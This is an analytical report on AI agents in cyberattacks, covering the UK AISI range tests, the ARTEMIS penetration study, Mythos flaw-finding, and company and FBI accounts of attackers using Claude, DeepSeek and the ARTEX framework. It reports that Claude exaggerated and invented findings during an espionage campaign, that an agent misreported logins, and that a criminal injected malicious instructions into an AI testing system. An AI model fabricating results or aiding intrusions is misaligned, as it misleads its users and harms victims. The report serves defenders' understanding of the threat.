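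AISI announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
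| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Headlines mostly reported GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test network, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, building a test and passing it are different tasks. The median cost of $168 is a better figure, and it is already close to the price at which thousands of small targets became worth attacking in the invented example of the lettings agency.

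How the models got in surprised AISI more than how quickly they did it. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about where the network might be weak, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which AISI had seen a model do in its ranges before. This matters especially for old and unusual systems. Nobody has written an exploit for a portal that one firm commissioned in 2014, so an agent that can experiment might get in where one limited to known methods might fail.

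The model broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on that network is probably above 78%, though it could still be well below 100%. With a rate below 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. The runs show that the model can break into Zero Energy reliably, but because they all attacked the same network, they don't show how many other networks of similar quality it could break into.

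A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. AISI describes this as starting from assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test is therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. This limitation is less reassuring for an organisation with an unsupported remote-access gateway, because the gateway may give an attacker that foothold. AISI plans to run separate tests with and without the foothold.

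Finally, AISI switched off the cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse to help with hacking. Customers do not get this version. OpenAI told The Guardian that it tightened the safeguards before launch, and it restricts a more permissive version to approved security users. The safeguards still fail sometimes. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to persuade it to ignore its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

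### What a range leaves out

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. AISI says the results therefore cannot show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network.

Tests by Irregular, a firm that evaluates models for AI companies, suggest that this gap matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, which require going unnoticed, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Stealth therefore does not seem to explain why Astra always solved Zero Energy and Sol never did.

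Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This may be consistent with AISI's result, because Zero Energy followed many good practices but not all, and the models started partly inside it.

An agent faces no consequences for being noticed in a cyber range. A failed guess uses a few tokens, and the agent tries something else. On a monitored network, the same guess may lead someone to lock an account or disconnect a machine. If each clumsy action had a 1% chance of alerting someone, an agent that took 300 of them would stay unnoticed only about 5% of the time.

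But a network like the lettings agency's may have nobody monitoring it, so the usual criticism of these tests applies less to the neglected systems that the warnings are mostly about than to the best-protected organisations.

Zero Energy is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This makes it easier for an agent to navigate, but it also leaves fewer mistakes to exploit, such as the passwords real employees leave in old files and the accounts they forget to close. When models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*), and none needed original research.

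### What a range may understate

AISI calls its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and one reason is its limited testing time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, by one of its researchers, explains that AISI often has only a short period with a model before its release and relies on automated tests to learn as much as it can. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a week before OpenAI launched it, whereas criminals have no such deadline. AISI accepts that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

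The software around a model can matter as much as the model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen set nine American and nine Chinese models against a live corporate network. Booz Allen (2026) scored how far each model got through seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, both with and without an initial login. Only Claude Mythos got through all seven stages unaided. The firm then gave an attack framework to the model ranked 15th, and that model matched the leader.

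Rankings of models tested without a framework are a weak guide to danger, because attackers can put a framework around a mediocre model. Only one model out of 18 could finish the job alone, but that should give owners little reassurance.

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published the same day as AISI's result. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's central judgement that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British enterprise networks. The NCSC is most worried about networks that do not meet Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security certificate, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, a fuller standard used for essential services. It thinks such attacks would probably be detectable and warns against taking the test as proof that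 AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

The claim is careful, though "a proportion" could mean 2% or 60%. It also does not follow from the range alone. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC official who wrote the post, was relying on the standard of security that the agency usually sees in British organisations. Outsiders cannot check what the agency sees, but it fits what auditors have found in government.

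In its accompanying advice, the NCSC says that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. It advises organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet and to install fixes on the rest within hours. It also says that owners should replace or remove any internet-facing legacy system that nobody can scan, update or monitor, and until then should assume that an intruder may already be inside.

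### Agents and professionals on a live network

One experiment used a real network, which lacks the artificial tidiness of a range. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professional testers and several AI agents tested the security of about 8,000 machines at a large university, with its permission. The researchers built one of the agents, a framework called ARTEMIS (unrelated to the attack framework ARTEX). ARTEMIS uses one model to direct others, assigns each of them a part of the network, and checks their findings before reporting them.

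The researchers scored participants on the difficulty and severity of the vulnerabilities they found. ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct. It sometimes reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page. The professionals made fewer mistakes of this kind.

One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run and another cost $59, while the researchers estimated that a professional tester costs $60 an hour. The cheaper version cost less than a third as much as the tester, a much smaller saving than the thirtyfold one in the invented lettings agency example. Other agents performed worse than ARTEMIS. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, scored below most of the humans, which is further evidence that the framework matters.

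The most relevant finding for old systems involves two remote-management controllers with the same vulnerability. These are small computers that let administrators control a server from a distance. Six of the ten professionals found the vulnerability on the newer controller, but none found it on the older one. The older controller's encryption was so outdated that modern web browsers would not load its page, and the professionals gave up. ARTEMIS did not depend on a browser, so it continued and gained access.

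One server is limited evidence. The professionals could have got past the obstacle, and the best of them probably would have with another day. But they had limited time and spent it where progress looked likely, so the case illustrates the advantage of exhaustive search.

Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote desktop, which requires looking at a screen and clicking. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface and reported less serious problems instead.

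ARTEMIS did not face normal defences either, because the university's IT staff knew about the study and approved suspicious actions that they would ordinarily have blocked. The study therefore tested ARTEMIS on a network with the clutter that ranges lack, but not against defenders who would block it. The study is also a year old, and the models it used came out before any model had finished The Last Ones.

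### Mythos and the decades-old flaws

An agent may break into a network using only publicly known flaws. Finding unknown flaws is a separate ability, and it matters to anyone who trusts old software because that software has survived years of scrutiny. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. Anthropic limited access to selected companies so that they could make repairs first.

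*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) described a few of the flaws. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an outsider crash a machine. Another had existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a program that many applications use to process video. A third, 17 years old, gave an outsider full control of file servers running the FreeBSD operating system.

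Researchers gave an agent the program's source code on an isolated machine and asked it to look for a vulnerability. The agent read the code to identify possible vulnerabilities, ran the program to test them, and wrote a report on any it confirmed. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

All three were in software that people still maintain, so the makers could fix them, though not in versions they had abandoned.

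Critics objected that outsiders could check very little of this. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic withheld the details. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, but the much larger total depended on the unreviewed reports being about as reliable. Anthropic did publish digital fingerprints of its unpublished reports, which can later prove that it had the reports in April but not that they were correct.

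AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws, made a different objection in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026). It gave the code containing some of Anthropic's showcase flaws to small, cheap models, many of them free to download. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. AISLE concluded that the advantage lies in the system around a model, not in one exceptional model.

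One objection is that AISLE had already done the hard part by choosing which code to show the models. Most of the models also reported the FreeBSD flaw in code where it had been fixed. Such false alarms are a serious problem when models scan large programs. If a program has 20,000 functions (the small units that make up its code) and ten are flawed, a model that catches 90% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones will produce about 2,000 reports, of which nine are real. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the sound ones, it will produce about 29 reports, which a person can read in a few days.

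AISLE replies that other software can do the filtering, and it had found flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, with a system of this type. Both sides are probably partly right. Small models can recognise a flaw when somebody directs them to it, and Mythos needed much less direction. The disagreement is about how special Mythos was, and it does not help owners of old software, because if AISLE is right, the ability to find such flaws was already widespread in April.

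Maintainers who used Mythos on their own programs had mixed results. Mozilla said that a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a small program that moves data across the internet, received a report that listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but only one was real, and it was not serious. Other AI tools had already checked curl's code, which may explain why Mythos found so little there, but most old software has not been checked this way.

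Another model, Astra, soon showed similar abilities to Mythos. SecurityWeek reports that, in OpenAI's tests, Astra found two zero-days by itself and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. AI developers can find serious flaws that human reviewers missed for decades, but Garrity's figures to June 2026 showed little criminal use of such flaws.

### How soon downloadable models catch up

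Companies that run a model on their own computers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. They cannot do this with an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run privately. AISI describes the release of such a model as irreversible, because users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. AISI tested Astra with its safeguards off. OpenAI's customers cannot use it that way now, but anyone could come close to those test conditions with an open-weight model of equal ability.

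The Decoder reports that in AISI's comparison of open and closed models on The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached about the level of Claude Opus 4.5, which put open models roughly seven months behind the leading closed ones. AISI's broader estimate, which the NCSC uses, is four to six months. The longer lag on this range is plausible, since small differences in reliability compound over a 32-step attack.

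OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, one of similar ability would arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The NCSC's broader estimate, that this will likely happen during 2027, is wiser because the lag is an average from past models and Zero Energy has so far been tried only on OpenAI's models. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models first. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which it did this itself, having models search its own cloud systems for configuration errors.

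Open models are also cheaper. A range test of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker has to pay for failed runs too, so the average cost of a success is the cost of a run divided by the chance that it works. At $1.19 a run, even a model that succeeded once in a hundred attempts would cost only $119 per success.

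The agents in the print-management campaign already ran on an open model, so the risk to weak systems mostly does not depend on when an open model can solve Zero Energy.

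## What have technology companies reported about attackers using agents?

Researchers use cyber ranges to test what agents can do. Most of the early evidence on whether criminals and spies use agents in the same way comes from technology companies, each of which sees only part of an attack. An AI developer can read what an attacker asked its model to do, but often can't see what happened on the victim's network. Security firms can examine the network, but have to work out how much of the attack a model carried out. Some of the best evidence comes from attackers who carelessly left their servers open for anyone to read.

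### Extortion and espionage in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The agent searched for weak remote-access systems, collected credentials and sorted the stolen files. It also studied victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Carlini and colleagues had predicted this kind of tailored extortion a few months earlier. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the intrusions began with compromised VPNs, which staff use to reach an office network from outside, and that a person directed the agent throughout.

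That second report, from November, mainly covers a more ambitious operation. Anthropic says that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means three to five, the group broke into between 10% and 17% of its targets.

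The group built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. The agents mapped networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and had to approve the use of an exploit, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of what data to take.

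Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the number and pace of its requests. The times in two worked examples allow a rough check. In one, the agent took one to four hours to find and use a flaw, and a person took two to ten minutes to review and approve its work. In the other, the agent took two to six hours to extract a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did about 1% to 14% of the work. Neither figure shows who was in control, because a person can choose a target in a minute and everything else follows from that choice.

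Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The group therefore had to check the agents' results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A state chose these targets for their value, so the case is weak evidence about neglected systems. It matters more because the group had to invent so little. Nearly all its tools were free security-testing programs, and most of its own work went into connecting them to the model, which other attackers could also do.

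### The missing technical evidence

Security researchers soon complained that Anthropic had listed no indicators of compromise, which reports of this kind normally include. These are traces, such as internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, found the omission suspicious and expected existing defences to catch the familiar tools the attackers had used. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to follow instructions so reliably when everybody else finds them frustrating to use. Anthropic also corrected its public summary, which had described thousands of requests per second. The corrected version gives thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

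The complaint about indicators is fair. Free tools leave few distinctive traces, but the attackers still had to connect from some network addresses, and without those no other organisation could check whether it had been a target. Tentler's doubt is less convincing now. Even at the time, it was plausible that a model that invented some of its findings could succeed in a handful of 30 attempts with people checking the results. Agents have since completed entire break-ins in AISI's ranges.

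*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later added some detail about one intrusion. The agent used a flaw in a public-facing web server, collected keys from the victim's cloud systems and used them to move between machines. A person directed the final download. All three authors work for Anthropic, so the paper is not independent confirmation of the company's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists indicators for several newer cases, which suggests that the criticism had some effect.

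### Firewalls and a water utility

In February 2026 Amazon described an attacker who fits the economic argument much better. A Russian-speaking person or small group, with limited skills and a financial motive, broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker looked for management pages that owners had left open to the internet and guessed weak passwords on accounts without two-factor authentication. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any flaws in the firewalls themselves.

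An attacker could get into 600 firewalls this way without AI. The attacker Amazon described used commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and work out what to do inside each network, where a person with few skills would otherwise have got stuck. The AI was often closer to an assistant than to an agent working alone. Even with AI, the attacker usually failed against networks with current updates and few openings, and moved on to easier ones because trying hundreds of networks took little effort.

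Amazon could describe the operation in this detail because the attacker had left plans and stolen settings on a publicly accessible server.

A case in Mexico is relevant to whether industrial equipment is too obscure for outsiders to attack. The security firm Gambit reported that an intruder used Claude and OpenAI's models to break into several Mexican public bodies over the winter of 2025–26. One victim was a water utility in the Monterrey area. Dragos, an industrial security firm, studied the records and reported that Claude had identified a server linked to the utility's control systems as a valuable target, apparently without being asked to look for one. Attempts to log in with likely passwords then failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder had reached the controls.

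The model identified the equipment, which used to take a specialist. It could not get past a password, so it is unknown whether it could have operated a pump.

### Two failures in May 2026

One Chinese-speaking hacker attacked some systems with an agent and others by hand, which allows an unusual comparison of the two methods. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could read the records because the agent exposed them by mistake. When the hacker told it to start a file server, it put the hacker's whole working directory on the internet, including target lists and logs of its attacks.

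In a session on 7 May, the agent, which ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek, started with a recently published flaw in a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations, one of which looked vulnerable, but its settings blocked the exploit. The agent judged the tool not worth more effort and surveyed ten other product families. It chose a program for automating office tasks, partly because an exploit for it was popular on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

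A search engine for internet-connected devices listed 25,209 installations of that program in China. The agent sampled about 100, checked the versions of roughly 40 and found three with the flaw. The exploit needed a web form that anyone could use, but every form the agent found required a login. It scanned more than 50 other installations and found no open form either. Meanwhile, the hacker manually attacked other systems, also through published flaws, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

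The hacker and the agent attacked different products, so their results can't be compared fairly. Unit 42 says the agent did hundreds of hours of analysis in minutes, which seems too high an estimate for checking the versions of 40 servers. But its warning that the agent only narrowly failed is reasonable. If none of 50 typical installations has an open form, the true share is probably below 6%, which could still be as many as 1,500 of the 25,209 installations, so the agent might well have found one if it had kept going.

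Four days after that session, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular web-based administration tool, and a criminal group planned to use it on a large scale. Google says in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that its discovery may have prevented the attack. Errors in the criminals' implementation probably also spoiled it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The case shows that criminals were using AI to look for unknown flaws by the spring of 2026, but not that they could exploit them effectively.

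### What 832 banned users did

Companies publish the striking cases of attackers using AI, so individual cases cannot show what attackers usually do with it. Guru and colleagues therefore studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted 13,873 recorded actions using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Most of the 832 users Anthropic had caught by March 2026 wanted help preparing attacks. About 67% used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a network, which is the part of an intrusion where an agent should make the most difference.

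Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score out of 100, based on the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Users who moved between machines with Claude's help averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users.

The rise is hard to interpret. Anthropic designed the score, its own model, Claude, graded the users' technical skill, and the researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the change. The analysis also covers only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it may over-represent people who did more.

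Guru and colleagues found that a user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). Unskilled users seem to have got nearly as much dangerous help as skilled ones, although the most skilled may also be the best at avoiding a ban. The Chinese espionage group scored the maximum of 100 while using 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each used. Guru and colleagues think the framework the group had built around the model made the difference. Booz Allen's later test supports this explanation, because a framework raised a middling model to the level of the best.

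### Agents in the reports of autumn 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found the espionage group's way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos, so the attacks didn't require the best models available.

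A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine, its military or the makers of its drones. Agents did much of the work, from preparing deceptive emails to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, while people mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. The operators usually gained access by tricking somebody into approving a login. They used stolen remote-access credentials to get into a North African government technology authority, where they stole more than 300,000 national identity records.

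Anthropic suspects several criminals of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. These criminals mostly began with stolen credentials too. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for keys that developers had left in the code. The same criminals went from one developer's stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

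Two undergraduates in Hunan, China, were among the operators of another campaign, which targeted about 50 organisations. The group's agents searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. When the group itself worked inside victims' networks, it had got in through weak or stolen credentials and exposed management pages, as well as through its automated exploits.

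Two attackers did use new methods. A French-speaking activist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, to take over at least four sites in a campaign against European political organisations and media. Claude helped develop and debug the exploit. A Russian-speaking criminal planted malicious instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which disclosed its credentials. The criminal tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

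The activist's month-long campaign used only stolen access keys for AI services. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters also switched their agents to victims' keys when they found them. An attacker with stolen keys pays almost nothing for the model because the bill goes to someone else. This is worse for defenders than the invented lettings agency example, in which each attempt cost the attacker £40.

In September, Google described an attacker motivated by money who compromised an organisation's cloud systems, then had agents plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. The attacker supplied a prompt and a set of instructions prepared in advance, according to CyberInsider. Google said at the time that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets.

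It changed that assessment on 16 November, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The new evidence was exploit_agent, the framework that turns security fixes into exploits, which was on a server its operator had left exposed. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the framework worked on popular web applications and automatically ran each exploit after drafting it. Comments in its settings were in Russian, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

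"No human in the loop" refers to the steps from the fix to the attack. A person still set up the framework and supplied its access keys, and one comment described it as a pilot. The server held victims' data, but also scripts for guessing passwords, so some of that data may have come from older methods. It also held scripts for removing rival intruders' hidden access tools, so the operator evidently expected to find websites that had already been broken into.

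Google also saw several groups use publicly available frameworks, including ARTEX, for parts of their intrusions. The FBI has issued an alert about ARTEX. One attacker used CAIRN against the American aerospace sector. Another used a modified version of PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia for vulnerabilities from late August to early October. Like the NCSC, Google finds such frameworks relatively easy to detect, because they "trade stealth for velocity" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Defenders must sort through many AI-written exploits that do not work.

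### How the attackers got in

The table below lists the 12 cases in which the companies describe how attackers gained access. Some attackers used several methods, and the table gives the main one.

| Case | Main way in, or attempted way in | Result | New? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Compromised remote-access connections | At least 17 victims | No |
| Chinese state espionage, 2025 | Flaw of a familiar type that the agent found in a web server | A handful of about 30 targets | Partly |
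| FortiGate firewalls | Weak passwords on exposed management pages | Over 600 devices | No |
| Mexican water utility's controls | Guessed passwords | Failed | No |
| DeepSeek agent and its owner | Published flaws | Agent failed, owner succeeded | No |
| Attack on an administration tool | Zero-day | Probably failed | Yes |
| Russian espionage | Deceptive login requests and stolen credentials | Several victims | No |
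| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Stolen or exposed credentials | Many victims | No |
| Hunan group | Weak or stolen credentials and exposed management pages | At least three victims | No |
| Attacks on AI companies | Malicious instructions to an AI testing system | Access keys stolen | Yes |
| French-speaking activist | Undocumented WordPress flaw | At least four websites | Yes |
| exploit_agent | Flaws that makers had just fixed | Some victims likely | No |

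In eight of the 12 cases, the attackers relied mainly on logins, exposed pages or published flaws. In three, they used something new, though one of those attacks probably failed. The true share of old methods may be higher, because Anthropic says it picked its September cases for being notable and novel. It may also be lower, because companies recognise familiar attacks more easily than new ones. Google counted 22 zero-days used by attackers in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025 (Markovic). One month doesn't establish a trend, but a similar table for 2027 could show more new methods.

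Attackers chose victims according to what they wanted. The spies and the activist picked organisations for who they were, then looked for a way in. The attacker Amazon reported and the DeepSeek agent started from a weakness and went after whichever systems had it, so even a small organisation with nothing special to steal could be a target.

These reports are good evidence that attackers using AI target unprotected systems. They are much weaker evidence about legacy systems, because the companies seldom say whether a victim's software or equipment was still supported. A firewall with a weak password, for example, might be new. Legacy systems share many of the same weaknesses, such as logins without multi-factor authentication, but these cases do not show that attackers chose any victim because its systems were old.

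Company reports show what can happen to well-maintained systems with permissions designed for people. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and used its access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The intruder also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says that agents did nearly all the work. Those companies could have installed every update and still lost their tokens, because the provider held them.

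## What have governments and victims confirmed since August 2026?

Until the autumn of 2026, most public evidence about AI agents in real attacks came from AI and security companies. Governments then began to describe such attacks, and a few victims confirmed breaches. Most of these statements concern ARTEX, an open-source framework that attackers began using within weeks of its release. The statements vary in reliability. A spokesperson may confirm an attack but decline to name the tool, and the officials who do name it often speak anonymously.

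### How ARTEX spread

A developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. According to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, press reports have identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. ARTEX contains no language model, so a user connects it to one and gives it a goal in ordinary words.

The fullest official account is the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November. ARTEX can run on Claude or GPT, but the consoles that attackers controlled mostly used Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family. The FBI says this is because these models are capable enough and fairly cheap, and show no obvious safeguards against this kind of work. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI can do little to stop most ARTEX attacks by closing accounts.

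On 8 October, after reports of abuse, the developer took the code off GitHub. In a statement posted there, the developer described ARTEX as a tool for learning and authorised testing, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and said there would be no more public releases. By then, anyone could have copied the code. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day, and the FBI also lists modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO.

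Each user runs a control console, a web page for giving the agents orders, and many users leave theirs visible to the whole internet. The FBI cited the security firm Censys's count of over 1,600 exposed consoles in early November. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that another firm, Intezer, found 8,427 between 1 June and 24 November. About 90% of them first appeared after the developer removed the code. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

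Intezer's total is much higher partly because it includes every console seen at any time, and half of them were reachable for about eight days or less. About 4,200 were online in the final week.

The figures show that removing the code did not stop ARTEX. It is unclear whether the removal attracted the new users, because news of attacks on South Korean banks was spreading at about the same time, and that publicity alone could have brought them in.

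These counts are a poor guide to the number of attackers. Many consoles belong to researchers and authorized testers, and a console that moves to a new internet address is counted twice. The share that belongs to attackers is unknown. Even if it were only 5%, attackers would have had about 210 consoles online in the last week of the count. Each console can run several attacks at once.

The Dutch government's cyber agency tested one copy of ARTEX in its laboratory. The copy took over an outdated server running GitLab, a program in which companies store their code, in 35 minutes and for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). That cost is less than a twentieth of the £40 assumed for an attempt on the lettings agency's portal. But an outdated server in a laboratory is an easy target, and one success isn't enough to estimate how often ARTEX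 fails.

### The FBI's alert

The FBI says attackers have used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and six other industries. Some intrusions went from first targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours.

According to the FBI, ARTEX works best against "peripheral systems receiving less security attention than flagship applications". The examples include supplier portals, employee apps, software that departments built for themselves, and "legacy services". The lettings agency's forgotten portal would fit this description well.

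This is the clearest official statement that agents are a particular danger to neglected systems. It is better evidence about neglect than about age, because legacy services are only one of its seven examples and the FBI does not say how many of the victims' systems were old. The entry points the FBI lists are mostly mistakes an owner can make on a system of any age. They include web interfaces with no login, weak administrator passwords, passwords left in web page code, and stolen remote-access credentials. Attackers also used well-known types of flaw in web applications.

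The FBI's list of what agents did next matches the NCSC's point about exhaustive search. Agents pulled more than 110,000 entries from a directory of users and machines, which no human intruder would read through. But security software blocked their attempts to move to the servers that control a network's accounts.

The FBI is not an independent source for all of this. Microsoft had already reported intrusions that took less than three hours, the console count comes from Censys, and the FBI cites other sources for much of the rest. The three-hour figure also applies only to some of the attacks, presumably the fastest, so a typical one may well take longer.

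The FBI also warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks. Adam Meyers, who leads work on attackers at the security firm CrowdStrike, says in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) that a few years ago many would-be hackers had the intent but lacked the skill, and now they need only the intent. This is plausible, and it fits what Guru and colleagues found about unskilled users of Claude. But the best-documented user of ARTEX is an experienced group aligned with the Chinese state that has been stealing data since 2021. Microsoft calls it Storm-0940.

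### South Korea and Japan

The FBI says attackers seeking money used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and took the personal information of about 67,000 people. This is the best-supported figure for harm in any ARTEX case. The breach was small compared with the Russian group's theft of identity records in North Africa, and a single intruder without AI could have taken as many records, since the number mostly depends on what the victim stored.

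Researchers have also linked ARTEX to attacks on Japanese financial institutions, and Greig describes national scandals in both countries. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that Zscaler, a security firm, found the campaign had targeted dozens of industries in several countries. China's foreign ministry denied any knowledge of the incidents.

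On the day of the FBI's alert, Amazon described other attackers who used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models. The attackers then used the stolen credentials to run the models that searched for more. Several Chinese-linked groups took part. The French-speaking activist had done something similar on a smaller scale. In a separate campaign, attackers used live deepfake video to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

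### ConnectWise and the FBI's correction

ConnectWise sells software for managing other organisations' computers. Its Cloud Backup product helps protect data, such as email and documents, that customers keep in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. The product needs standing permission to enter each customer's tenant, the organisation's separate area within one of these online services. In October, attackers used stolen Cloud Backup credentials to try to enter tenants through that permission. ConnectWise shut down several services.

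Customers could not have protected themselves by installing updates, as was also true when a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate attacked the software provider. Microsoft 365 could not easily tell ConnectWise's program from an intruder who had its credentials.

In its November alert, the FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". The text that a Kansas news site reprinted six days later, Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says instead that it "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to more than 2,250 tenants. In the first version, intruders got into all of those organisations, whereas in the second they tried to sign in to all of them and may have succeeded at anywhere from a few to most.

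The second version agrees with what Microsoft had said in October. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) reported at the time that intruders had attempted sign-ins and, in some accounts, explored or changed application credentials. The error may come from a sentence quoted in Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026), in which Microsoft's researchers wrote that the group used ARTEX to "reach" those tenants. A hurried reader could take "reach" to mean that the group got in.

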